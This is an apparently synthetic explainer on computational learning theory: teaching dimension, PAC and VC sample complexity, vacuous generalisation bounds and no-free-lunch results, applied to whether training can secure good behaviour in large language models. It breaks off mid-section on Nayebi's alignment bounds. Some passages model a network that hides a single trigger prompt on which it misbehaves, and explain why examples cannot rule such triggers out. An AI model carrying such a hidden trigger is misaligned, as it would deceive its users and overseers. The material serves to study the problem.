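# Are worst-case teaching and sample-complexity bounds vacuous for frontier AI behaviour spaces?

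## What do teaching dimension and sample complexity measure?

Computational learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs to learn a rule. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the property that determines whether a learner can learn a family of rules from random data. Leslie Valiant recast the problem in 1984 as "probably approximately correct" learning. In 1991, Goldman and Kearns, and independently Shinohara and Miyano, asked how few examples a learner would need if a helpful teacher chose them.

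Teaching-dimension and sample-complexity bounds are theorems, and they apply to large language models as they do to anything else that learns from data. A developer who wants a model to answer some requests and refuse others shows it a finite number of examples and hopes it will behave correctly on prompts outside that set. The bounds give the number of examples that would justify that hope. For the whole range of things a large model could do, that number is more than any developer could supply, yet developers plainly do shape their models with far fewer. Whether this makes the theory irrelevant depends on what the bounds measure.

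### Behaviours, examples and bias

Here, a *behaviour* is a function from inputs to outputs. In the simplest case, the inputs are prompts and the two outputs are acceptable and not acceptable. A *labelled example* is an input paired with the output the teacher wants for it. The *behaviour space*, or hypothesis class (H), is the set of behaviours the learner might end up with. H can be tiny or enormous. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives as one example of a finite class all the predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits could implement.

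Each example rules out the behaviours that give a different output on its input. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard name, version space, for all the behaviours in the class that are still consistent with the examples. If the version space holds more than one behaviour, which one the learner adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one behaviour over others that fit the same examples. (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term more narrowly, for the designer's choice of H before seeing any data.) A learner with no bias, for which every possible function remains a candidate until an example rules it out, learns nothing about a prompt it has not seen.

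A small class of n + 1 behaviours on n prompts illustrates most of the ideas in this section. One behaviour, "never misbehaves", is acceptable on every prompt. Each of the others misbehaves on exactly one prompt, and no two misbehave on the same one. Together, these are the possible behaviours of a model with at most one hidden trigger. The target can be any behaviour in the class, whether or not anyone would want it. If the target misbehaves on prompt 7, the correct label for prompt 7 is "not acceptable".

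### Teaching dimension

Suppose a teacher knows the target behaviour and may pick any correctly labelled examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the *teaching dimension* of a class as the number of examples this teacher needs for the target that is hardest to teach. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, have a compact way of writing it. If Cons(S, H) stands for the behaviours in H that fit the examples S, then, with slightly tidied symbols,

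TD(H) = max over h in H of min { |S| : Cons(S, H) = {h} }.

For a target h, the inner part finds the smallest set of examples that rules out every other target. The outer part then picks the target for which this set is largest.

The examples must rule out every other behaviour because Goldman and Kearns wanted teaching to succeed with any learner whose answer fits the examples, however badly it chooses among the behaviours that remain. The requirement also stops the teacher and learner from using a prearranged code. If they could agree that the i-th prompt stands for the i-th behaviour, one example would be enough to teach any behaviour, and the measure would be useless.

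The one-bad-prompt class has teaching dimension n. To teach "never misbehaves", the teacher can only show prompts labelled "acceptable", and each one rules out only the behaviour that misbehaves on that prompt. There are n such rivals, so the teacher needs all n examples. Every other target takes one example, the bad prompt with its bad label, because no other behaviour in the class fits it. No class of n + 1 behaviours can have a higher teaching dimension, because a teacher never needs more than one example per rival. With infinitely many prompts, the teaching dimension is infinite. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) gives the general rule that an infinite teaching dimension means no finite number of examples solves the teaching problem.

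Teaching dimension is a maximum over targets, so it can be much larger than the average. Averaged over the n + 1 targets here, the best teacher needs 2n/(n + 1) examples, just under two. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever a teaching dimension is as large as the class allows, deleting one well-chosen behaviour reduces it to one. In this class, that behaviour is "never misbehaves", the one a developer would want.

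The figure depends just as much on assuming an arbitrary learner. Zilles, Lange and colleagues observed in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011) that a learner who knows the teacher is trying to help could conclude the equivalent of "never misbehaves" from one acceptable example, because a helpful teacher would have shown a bad prompt if there were one. A learner that prefers simple behaviours can also need fewer examples.

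### Learning from random examples

Most training data do not come from a perfect teacher. The number of extra examples a learner needs without one depends on the problem. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of finding a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner given random labelled points needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that chooses its own points, halving the remaining interval each time, needs about 10. A learner with a perfect teacher needs two, one just to each side of the cutoff.

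The standard model for random data is *PAC (probably approximately correct) learning*. The learner receives inputs drawn independently from a distribution D, each with the target's label. The error of a learned behaviour is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh input from D. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, a class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a number m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution and every target in the class, m(ε, δ) examples suffice to bring the error to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such number is the *sample complexity*. Here ε allows for small mistakes and δ for bad luck, such as drawing the same uninformative prompt over and over.

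For a finite class, an upper bound has a short proof. The proof assumes that the target is in the class and that the learner returns some behaviour that fits all m examples.

1. Call a behaviour bad if its error is above ε. It agrees with the target on one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and on all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad behaviours, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H| e^(−εm).
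3. Set this to be at most δ and solve for m:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, so even a very large class can need relatively few examples. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, count about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters over a 128-symbol alphabet. If each string is treated as a program, the formula gives 515 examples for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include the computation needed to search 10²¹ programs for one that fits the examples, which Singhal and colleagues consider the main obstacle.

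For the one-bad-prompt class, |H| is n + 1, so about ln(n + 1)/ε random examples are enough, plus ln(1/δ)/ε for confidence. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,700 examples for a million prompts and about 3,100 for a trillion. These figures assume that some behaviour in the class fits the labels perfectly. Without that assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a bound of 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², which raises the million-prompt figure to about 350,000.

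### VC dimension

Counting behaviours is a crude way to measure a class, and it fails when the class is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead measured a class by the labellings it can produce. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the set, some behaviour in the class produces it. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Shattering matters because it makes evidence useless. If a class shatters 2m inputs and the learner has seen m of them, every labelling of the remaining inputs is still possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David turn this into a theorem: for any learning algorithm whatever, there is a target in the class and a distribution for which, after m examples, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. In the other direction, a finite VC dimension d is enough for learning. The sample complexity lies between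 two expressions,

C₁ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε ≤ m(ε, δ) ≤ C₂ (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on the class.

The one-bad-prompt class shatters any single prompt, since some behaviour is acceptable on it and another is not, but it shatters no pair, because no behaviour misbehaves on two prompts. Its VC dimension is therefore 1 for every n, so the number of random examples needed does not have to grow with n. The ln(n + 1) above came from a cruder argument and is unnecessary. Only prompts that appear fairly often can push the error past ε, and there can be only about 1/ε of these, however many rare prompts there are.

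The teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension by any amount, and it can also fall below it. Goldman and Kearns built a class of n behaviours in which each behaviour has one input that it alone labels positive, and the labels on another log₂ n inputs encode the behaviour's number in binary. A teacher can identify any behaviour by showing the one input that only it labels positive, so the teaching dimension is 1. The binary inputs can take every possible labelling, so the VC dimension is log₂ n. A large value of one quantity is therefore no evidence about the other.

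### Exactly right, or right most of the time

Teaching "never misbehaves" takes a million examples even with a perfect teacher, while learning it takes 1,700 random ones, because the two figures use different standards of success. Teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to rule out every other behaviour, whereas PAC learning only requires finding a behaviour that is rarely wrong.

The PAC requirement can be weak. If all million prompts are equally likely, a learner can meet it by picking any behaviour in the class without any data. Any two behaviours disagree on at most two prompts, so the learner's error is at most two in a million, far below the 1% limit. The 1,700 examples are needed only for distributions that put a lot of weight on a few prompts. Even after seeing them, the learner may choose a behaviour that misbehaves on some prompt without violating the guarantee.

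Random examples can also identify the target exactly, but more of them are needed. Under the same uniform distribution, an error below one in a million means no error at all. With ε set at that level, the finite-class bound is roughly 17 million examples, compared with the teacher's million, because random draws keep repeating prompts already seen. Goldman and Kearns mention a weaker requirement, under which the teacher must eliminate only rivals that are not close to the target, but their own definition requires eliminating every rival.

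### Three kinds of worst case

Both measures are "worst-case" measures, an expression that can refer to the target behaviour, to the data distribution or to a single input.

A guarantee is worst-case over *target behaviours* if it has to cover the hardest behaviour in the class. Teaching dimension and PAC sample complexity are both worst-case in this sense, so neither is smaller when the behaviour a developer wants is an easy one.

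A guarantee is worst-case over *data distributions* if it has to hold for every distribution D. PAC learning requires this, and the requirement can be hard to meet. The blog post *VC Theory Overview* points out that some classes are learnable when inputs are uniform but not in general. Teaching dimension involves no distribution because the teacher picks the inputs.

A worst-case guarantee over *single inputs* means being right on every prompt, including one that nobody would type by accident. Exact identification provides this guarantee, but PAC learning does not. PAC learning must succeed under every distribution D, but its error is an average over D, and the training examples come from that same D. Someone who searches for a bad prompt after training is drawing from a different distribution, so the theorem does not apply.

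Teaching dimension therefore assumes the most helpful possible teacher, but also the hardest target and a learner that may choose badly whenever the examples leave it a choice. If the teaching dimension is high, even the best teacher needs many examples to teach the hardest target to a learner this unconstrained.

### When is a bound vacuous?

The finite-class bound also limits the error for a given number of examples, m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every behaviour that fits the examples has an error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m. For the ten-character programs, this limit is 10% with 515 examples and 260% with 20. The 260% limit is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

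A bound on error is *vacuous* if it is no better than what was known without any data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses the word in this sense and gives an example. For a handwritten prompt that asks a language model to detect hate speech, one of the paper's calculations put the error at no more than 198%, while the measured error on test data was 14.5%. When the task is to predict the next word and the loss is in bits, the bound is compared with the loss of a random guess. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) puts that loss at 15.6 bits for the small language model GPT-2, so a bound of 20 bits would be vacuous. Bounds built on VC dimension are often vacuous for modern language models because the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with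 Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) notes. The paper then turns to PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalise a model for its distance from a prior.

The finite-class formula gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed, so fewer might be enough. When that number exceeds the data available, the formula no longer guarantees how well the model will perform, but the model may still perform well, as it did with the hate-speech prompt.

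Showing that a given number of examples is too few requires a lower bound. The VC lower bound establishes that every learning algorithm needs that much data on some target and some distribution, but these can differ from one algorithm to another. In the comments on *VC Theory Overview*, a reader suggested that the bounds are vacuous for neural networks. The reply was that they are in a sense tight, but for a setting in which an adversary may choose the data to oppose the learner's bias. Teaching dimension is limited in a different way, because it counts the examples needed for every consistent learner to succeed. In the one-bad-prompt class, n − 1 acceptable examples always leave one rival hypothesis that fits them, so some consistent learner will get "never misbehaves" wrong, even though a learner that assumes good behaviour until it sees a bad prompt gets it right with no examples.

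## How large do the bounds become for a language model, and what follows from that?

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments it processes, and every prompt is exactly 100 tokens long. There are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. A behaviour labels each prompt "allow" or "refuse", so there are 2^(10⁵⁰⁰) behaviours.

This class contains every possible labelling, so it shatters the whole set of prompts and its VC dimension is 10⁵⁰⁰, the number of prompts. Its teaching dimension is also 10⁵⁰⁰ because, whatever the target, a teacher who leaves out a single prompt fails to rule out the behaviour that differs from the target on that prompt alone. Neither measure could be larger for this set of prompts. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever collect 10⁵⁰⁰ examples.

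A learner can cope with 10⁵⁰⁰ candidates. Madras and colleagues studied a different learning problem, in which the developer leaves the model unchanged and searches for the best prompt. With the same vocabulary and length, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ candidate prompts. The finite-class formula uses only the logarithm of that number, about 1,151, so roughly 115,000 examples would be enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence, provided that some prompt fits all the labels. With fewer than about 1,150 examples the bound is vacuous, and Madras and colleagues warn that the size of the prompt space can have this effect when data are scarce. Learning becomes infeasible when there are instead 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs whose labels are all independent of one another, because each further input doubles the number of candidates.

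### Counting only what a network can express

No real model can produce every labelling. A network with 10¹² parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) possible settings and can express at most that many behaviours. The finite-class formula then gives, for an error of 1%,

ln|H| ≤ 1.6 × 10¹³ × ln 2 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³,

m ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ / 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ examples.

The confidence term adds only a few hundred examples. If no setting of the network fits the labels perfectly, the bound rises to about 2 × 10¹⁷ examples.

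A quadrillion examples is far fewer than 10⁵⁰⁰, but still far out of reach. With a million labelled examples, the same formula limits the error to 1.1 × 10¹³ / 10⁶, which is about 11 million, or 1.1 billion percent. The limit drops to 100% only at about 11 trillion examples.

The network's limited number of parameters does not reduce the teaching dimension. Storing one particular 100-token prompt takes about 1,700 bits, a negligible part of the network's capacity. If the network can compare its input with a stored prompt and misbehave only when they match, its class contains the whole one-bad-prompt class over 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. To teach "never misbehaves", a teacher must then show every one of those prompts.

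| Class of behaviours on 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts | Teaching dimension | ln\|H\| | Random examples sufficient for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one bad prompt | 10⁵⁰⁰ | about 1,151 | about 115,000 |
| Network with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits | 10⁵⁰⁰, if it can store a trigger | at most 1.1 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ |
| All behaviours | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 6.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹ | about 7 × 10⁵⁰¹ |

Counting settings is crude, since many settings compute the same function, but a better count would not change the picture much. For networks built from units that are either on or off, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives an upper bound of order p log p on the VC dimension, where p is the number of parameters. For a lower bound, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer network with 2n + k weights that can produce any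 labelling of any n inputs with k coordinates each. With 10¹² weights of unlimited precision, a network of this design shatters almost 5 × 10¹¹ inputs.

That permits a lower bound on the number of examples. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, proves that when the number of examples m exceeds half the VC dimension d, every learning method has some target and distribution for which the error is above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1/100. For d = 5 × 10¹¹, guaranteeing 1% error with 99% confidence therefore takes at least 1.6 trillion examples. Better mathematics might lower the worst-case requirement for such a network from a quadrillion examples to a few trillion, but not below 1.6 trillion.

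### The argument from vacuity

Someone could argue from these figures that training cannot secure good behaviour. Suppose a developer has a million labelled requests. An astronomical number of behaviours fit all of them and differ on everything else. The general theorems that connect examples to unseen prompts need a quadrillion examples. Tighter proofs could not bring that down to a million, because for every training method there is a target on which even a hundred billion examples leave a substantial error. More computation adds no labels, and a bigger model only enlarges the class of possible behaviours. On this argument, the developer has no grounds for expecting the model to behave well on new prompts.

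Every premise here is true, at least for networks like the one above. The conclusion needs more than they provide.

The quadrillion is only an upper bound, so a developer with fewer examples lacks that guarantee but may still succeed. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes this point about the classical theory as a whole: a simple class is necessary for a guarantee that holds under every distribution, but a complex class may work well on a restricted set of distributions that suits it. Large networks succeed where the theorems' conditions do not hold, so their success does not refute the theorems.

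The lower bound is a more serious premise, but it shows only that each method fails on some target. For the argument to work, the developer's method must fail on the target the developer wants. A rich class contains easy targets as well as hard ones. Sutherland, replying to a similar inference about how much computation learning requires, gives the example of a model that answers every input with "banana please". A network that can shatter half a trillion inputs can also learn that behaviour from very little data.

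Part of the argument still holds. If an astronomical number of candidates fit the examples and the model nevertheless behaves well on new prompts, something other than the examples must have favoured a good candidate. The developer is therefore relying on an inductive bias, whether or not anyone can identify it.

### No free lunch

The result that a hard target exists is usually called a *no-free-lunch theorem*, because no learning method does well on every problem. Sutherland proves it for a class of VC dimension at least 2m, and the proof is short enough to follow in full.

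1. Take 2m inputs that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and label each by tossing a fair coin. Some behaviour in the class matches whatever labels come up.
2. A training set of m examples covers at most half of these inputs. On the others, the labels are independent of everything the learner has seen, so it gets half of them wrong on average. Its average error is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.
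3. If the average over all labellings is at least ¼, at least one labelling must give an expected error of ¼ or more. That labelling is the hard target.
4. Error cannot exceed 1, so an expected error of ¼ means that the error is at least ⅛ with probability at least 1/7.

The proof fixes the learning method first, then finds the hard target among random labellings. The VC bounds are close to tight in this adversarial setting. Any learner that fits its examples does about as well there as any other, because an opponent who knows the learner's bias can always choose a target that makes the bias a disadvantage. A developer who wants a model to refuse certain requests chooses that target for reasons unrelated to making it hard for gradient descent to learn.

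An unbiased learner still cannot generalise when we remove the adversary and average over all possible targets. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. Among the functions from n inputs to k labels, exactly k^(n−m) fit a given set of m examples, and at any input outside that set they divide equally among the k labels. For the allow-or-refuse class, after a million examples or a trillion, exactly half of the behaviours that fit the examples allow any given new prompt and half refuse it.

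Their worked example uses functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess what 0 maps to. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, with about 15 quintillion giving each possible answer. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x and answer 0. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9.

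The finite-class bound is the same for f₁'s class as for f₂'s, because each contains 361 functions. The first class consists of the straight lines a₁x + a₀ modulo 19, and the second of the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ modulo 19. The small number of straight lines is therefore no reason to prefer f₁. Choosing a small class makes it less likely that a function fits the examples by accident, but the bound does not show which small class contains the truth. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same distinction. There are proofs in learning theory about the gap between training error and true error, but the question of whether the class was sensible stays informal.

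Sutherland observes in the notes that the world is not uniformly random and that some kinds of class have worked better than others in the past. In the later paper, Ebtekar, Sutherland and colleagues apply the counting argument to this past experience, treating each past learning problem as a single example and the next problem as a new input. Among all the possibilities consistent with the problems already solved, every possible next problem appears equally often. The paper gives a toy version of evolution in which each creature carries a fixed function and survives the day only if it answers that day's input correctly. If the initial population is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

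This argument is correct but very general. The same count would show that nobody has grounds to expect the sun to rise or a bridge to hold, so it cannot show that language models are unusually untrustworthy. It does show that any claim about unseen prompts rests partly on an assumption that does not come from the examples. A developer therefore has to ask how good the available assumptions are.

### Why sharper proofs did not remove the problem

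For some years, theorists hoped to avoid the question by bounding only the functions that training can reach. A network's *nominal* class, everything its weights could express, is huge, but the *effective* class that training reaches might be small. If so, the bound could be small too, without any assumption about the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training standard image classifiers on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. On CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten categories, a version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted the random labels perfectly. It was trained with no explicit regularisation (no added penalty or other technique to discourage overfitting). Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Trained the same way on the true labels, the network also fitted its training data perfectly,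 but reached 85.75% on the test images. In a larger experiment on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

The two CIFAR10 runs share the network, the training procedure, the images and the number of examples. A valid bound on error that depends only on these must be at least 90% to cover the random-label run, so it must also be at least 90% for the real-label run, where the error was 14%. Regularisation raised accuracy on the real labels to 89.05%, but most of the regularised networks could still fit noise, so the effective class was still not small in the sense the bounds require.

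Later bounds therefore depended on the trained network. They were typically a product of measures of the size of its weights, or of how far the weights had moved during training, divided by the square root of the number of examples and by the *margin* (how decisively the network classified its training data). Training on real labels tends to give smaller weights and larger margins than training on random ones, so such a bound can at least be smaller for real labels.

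Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these bounds could get larger with more training data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training set had a large margin. As the number of training examples, m, increased, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^(0.68), because the weights grew faster than the square root of m in the bounds' denominator. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

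They then proved that, in some settings, the usual kind of repair cannot work. It relies on *uniform convergence*, which requires training error and true error to be close for all the behaviours in a class at once. Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few coordinates that carry a signal and a very large number that carry random noise. After one pass of gradient descent, the signal contributes 4 to the classifier's score in favour of the right label. On a new input, the noise coordinates contribute almost nothing, because the new noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the training data, so the classifier is almost always right.

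Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set makes the classifier wrong on every example. The classifier had memorised that noise, which contributed about 32 to the score on each training example. After the reversal it contributes about −32, which outweighs the signal. The reversed set is exactly as probable a sample as the original. A uniform bound has to cover nearly all probable samples together with all the classifiers they lead to, so it must cover this classifier paired with the reversed set. The classifier's true error is at most ε, but its error on the reversed set is 1, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class includes only classifiers that gradient descent returns and that have a tiny error.

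Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns particular constructed problems, and they state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. The theorem also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, although they show that the PAC-Bayes bounds they examined face the same obstacle in their examples. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) summarises the result more broadly, as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. The LessWrong post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* says that the field still has no adequate replacement. Leroux and colleagues are more hopeful about bounds that cover only the region of parameter space that training visits.

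### Can any bound be tight?

The failure of one proof technique doesn't rule out others. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers all of them together. A bound is *uniformly tight* if it stays close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Such a bound would also be an *estimator*, because anyone could use it to calculate roughly how often the model errs from the training set and the learned behaviour. So if no function of these two can estimate the true error, no uniformly tight bound exists, whether it uses weights, margins or some quantity not yet proposed.

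They proved that no such function exists when data are scarce relative to the class. If the class has VC dimension d and the training set has n ≤ d/2 examples, every estimator is off by about ⅛ or more on a large share of cases.

Suppose the class shatters d equally likely inputs, and the true labelling is picked at random. One learner happens to be biased towards exactly this labelling, so it returns it and has error 0. Another learner returns a random labelling that fits the n training examples. It has seen at most n of the d inputs and is wrong on about half of the others, so its error is at least about (d − n)/(2d). An estimator of the learner's error is given the training set and the returned labelling. In both cases that labelling is a random one among those that fit the examples, so the estimator cannot tell the two learners apart. Its best compromise is to guess halfway between the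 two errors, which is off by about (d − n)/(4d) in each case. That is ⅛ when n = d/2 and about ¼ when n is tiny compared with d.

Gastpar and colleagues summarise the result as estimators failing on at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution. Under the formal theorem, an estimator either misses by a certain margin more than half the time on the lucky learners, or misses by that margin on roughly half of all pairs of an arbitrary fitting learner and a distribution. For the network that shatters 5 × 10¹¹ inputs, the margin is about 25 percentage points with a million labelled examples. Always answering "25%" without looking at the data would do about as well on these cases as the best possible formula.

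The inputs in this theorem can be ordinary. Gastpar and colleagues suggest a standard set of natural images, with half used for training. The labels are unusual because the theorem gives equal weight to every way of labelling those images, and nearly all of these labellings are noise. The figure of "49% of combinations" is therefore not an estimate of how often bounds fail on the problems people work on. Gastpar and colleagues state that the theorem does not show any specific bound to be loose for a specific algorithm and distribution. It explains why bounds that have to hold everywhere are so often loose, because a bound that cannot distinguish good cases from bad ones has to be large for both.

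### Learning well and knowing it

An estimator that also uses knowledge of the learning algorithm has an advantage. For example, if the algorithm always returns the same behaviour whatever its data, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. Similarly, a bound designed for gradient descent might succeed where a general one fails.

The second main theorem of Gastpar and colleagues limits this hope, as can be seen with parity functions. A parity function looks at certain positions in a string of bits and gives 1 if the number of 1s there is odd and 0 if it is even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so when strings are drawn uniformly at random, a learner that returns a parity function has a true error of either 0 or 50%.

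Suppose there are too few examples to identify the target, so the learner favours one family of parity functions. It can do well if the target belongs to that family. If not, the examples may still happen to fit some member of the family, and the learner then returns that member and is wrong on half of all strings. The training set looks the same in both cases, so even someone who knows the algorithm completely cannot tell which has occurred. For a broad set of such learners, Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimator of the learner's error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 0.14, or at least 0.32 if the learner is deterministic and has six or more examples. For a related problem with 11 labels instead of two, every estimator is off by about 45 points with probability above 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

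The general theorem applies when there are too few examples for any method to learn all the targets, the algorithm learns some subset of them well, and training sets from that subset often look like training sets from the rest. In that case, the better the algorithm does on the subset, the less accurately anyone can estimate its error across all the targets.

That sentence needs two qualifications. First, the certainty must come from the training data alone. A developer can also set examples aside and test the finished model on them, but Gastpar and colleagues deliberately exclude this because they regard a test as a measurement after the fact, not a theory of when learning works. Second, the certainty must extend to targets outside the favoured family. A developer who is entitled to assume that the target lies inside the family can simply and accurately estimate the learner's error as zero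 or close to it.

How far the theorem applies in practice is debatable. Networks can express parity functions, and certain architectures can learn suitable subsets of them by gradient descent, so the result covers some networks. No one has shown that ordinary requests to a language model resemble parity problems, where a slightly wrong guess at the function is as bad as a random one. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may reject their definition of scarce data, or see no need for a bound to be tight everywhere. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks also state an assumption, which could describe the distributions on which the bound is tight or restrict the algorithm, in particular by ruling out the kind of bias that makes its errors undetectable. Data-dependent bounds are attempts to make such assumptions useful.

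### Which assumptions help?

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, required estimators to succeed only on average over a fixed collection of distributions, rather than on every one. Even so, for any class of large VC dimension d and at most √d/10 examples, there is a set of targets such that, for every learner biased towards that set, every estimator is off by at least ¼ with probability at least 1/6. For d = 5 × 10¹¹, this covers training sets of up to about 70,000 examples. The range between √d and d examples, which includes a million, was still open.

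The paper also shows that if removing a block of training examples barely changes an algorithm's loss on certain distributions, a tight bound exists for that algorithm on those distributions. The parity learners fail this condition badly, since one more example can switch them from one function to another that disagrees with the first on half of all inputs. A developer could in principle investigate whether fine-tuning a language model is stable in this sense, which is a much more specific question than whether the model's class is too large.

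*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reduces the obstacle to an example without a learning algorithm. One of 2ⁿ + 1 yes-or-no properties always holds, and each of the others holds half the time, like a coin toss. An analyst looks at n samples, selects the property that held most often, and wants to know how often it holds in general. Each coin-toss property holds in all n samples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ of them, so there is a fair chance that exactly one does. The analyst then has two properties with identical perfect records, one with a true rate of 100% and one with a true rate of 50%, and no calculation on the same samples can tell them apart. The problem arises because the analyst uses the same data to choose among a vast number of candidates and to assess the choice.

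The paper also describes a case in which this can be overcome. Suppose a developer trains a base classifier and then patches it by storing the correct answer to every training example it gets wrong. The patched system makes no errors on its training data, however bad the base classifier is, so its training error is useless as an estimate of its true error. The true error is the probability that a new input is absent from the training set and the base classifier gets it wrong. Feldman and colleagues estimate this by counting the training examples that occurred exactly once and that the base classifier got wrong, then dividing by n, the size of the training set. The idea comes from Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species.

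If the base classifiers come from a class of VC dimension d, the mean squared error of this estimate is at most of the order of d log(n/d)/n, for every distribution and every labelling. The estimate therefore stays accurate however many exceptions the patched system memorises, as long as d is small compared with n. This accuracy depends on the assumption that the system was built from a simple rule that generalises and a set of stored exceptions to it.

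## Do the published complexity barriers show that alignment is infeasible?

Several recent papers draw strong conclusions about AI safety from very large numbers of possible behaviours, tasks or contexts. Nayebi's bounds on agreement are theorems, but their practical consequences are mild unless the number of separate objectives is extremely large. Yao's claim that safe machine learning is mathematically impossible rests on proofs that contain mistakes. Two shorter papers, both on human feedback, make less sweeping claims than Yao's, and their results depend heavily on how the problem is set up.

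### Agreement between people and machines

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a communication problem. N agents, some human and some AI, try to agree about M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D states. For a language model, a state is a prompt or a longer interaction, including any use of tools. The agents begin with different beliefs about how likely each state is and exchange messages such as ratings and preferences. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

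The agents in the basic model are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. Nayebi reasons that if agreement is hard for them, it will be at least as hard for real people and machines.

The most general result is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method of communication needs

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω means "at least some constant times". Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, proves this with M tasks that have nothing in common, so that progress on one is no help with another. For each task, each pair of agents has to narrow down a number between 0 and 1 to a window of width 2ε, which takes about log₂(1/(2ε)) bits. The total is the sum over all pairs and tasks.

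With 1,000 objectives, one person, one AI system and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 × 4 × log₂(100), or about 27,000 bits, up to the constant. Counting pairs and windows directly, as in the proof, gives about 5,600 bits. Even the larger figure amounts to only 27,000 yes-or-no answers, which would take 450 hours at a minute each. The AI system may also have already learned some of this information in pretraining.

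The N² comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, including every pair of people. With 1,000 agents, the formula gives about 7 billion bits. A developer who only wants the model to predict each person's scores needs about 7 million bits, because the people don't have to agree with one another.

The bound becomes prohibitive when M approaches D and nearly every state has its own objective. With the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts from the earlier example, two agents would need more than 10⁵⁰¹ bits. This is again the class of all behaviours, where knowing the right answer to one prompt gives no information about the right answer to any other. Nayebi's conclusion that nobody can encode "all human values" is correct if human values are this unstructured.

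### When the number of states enters the bound

Nayebi gets a larger bound by adding assumptions:

Ω(M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))) bits.

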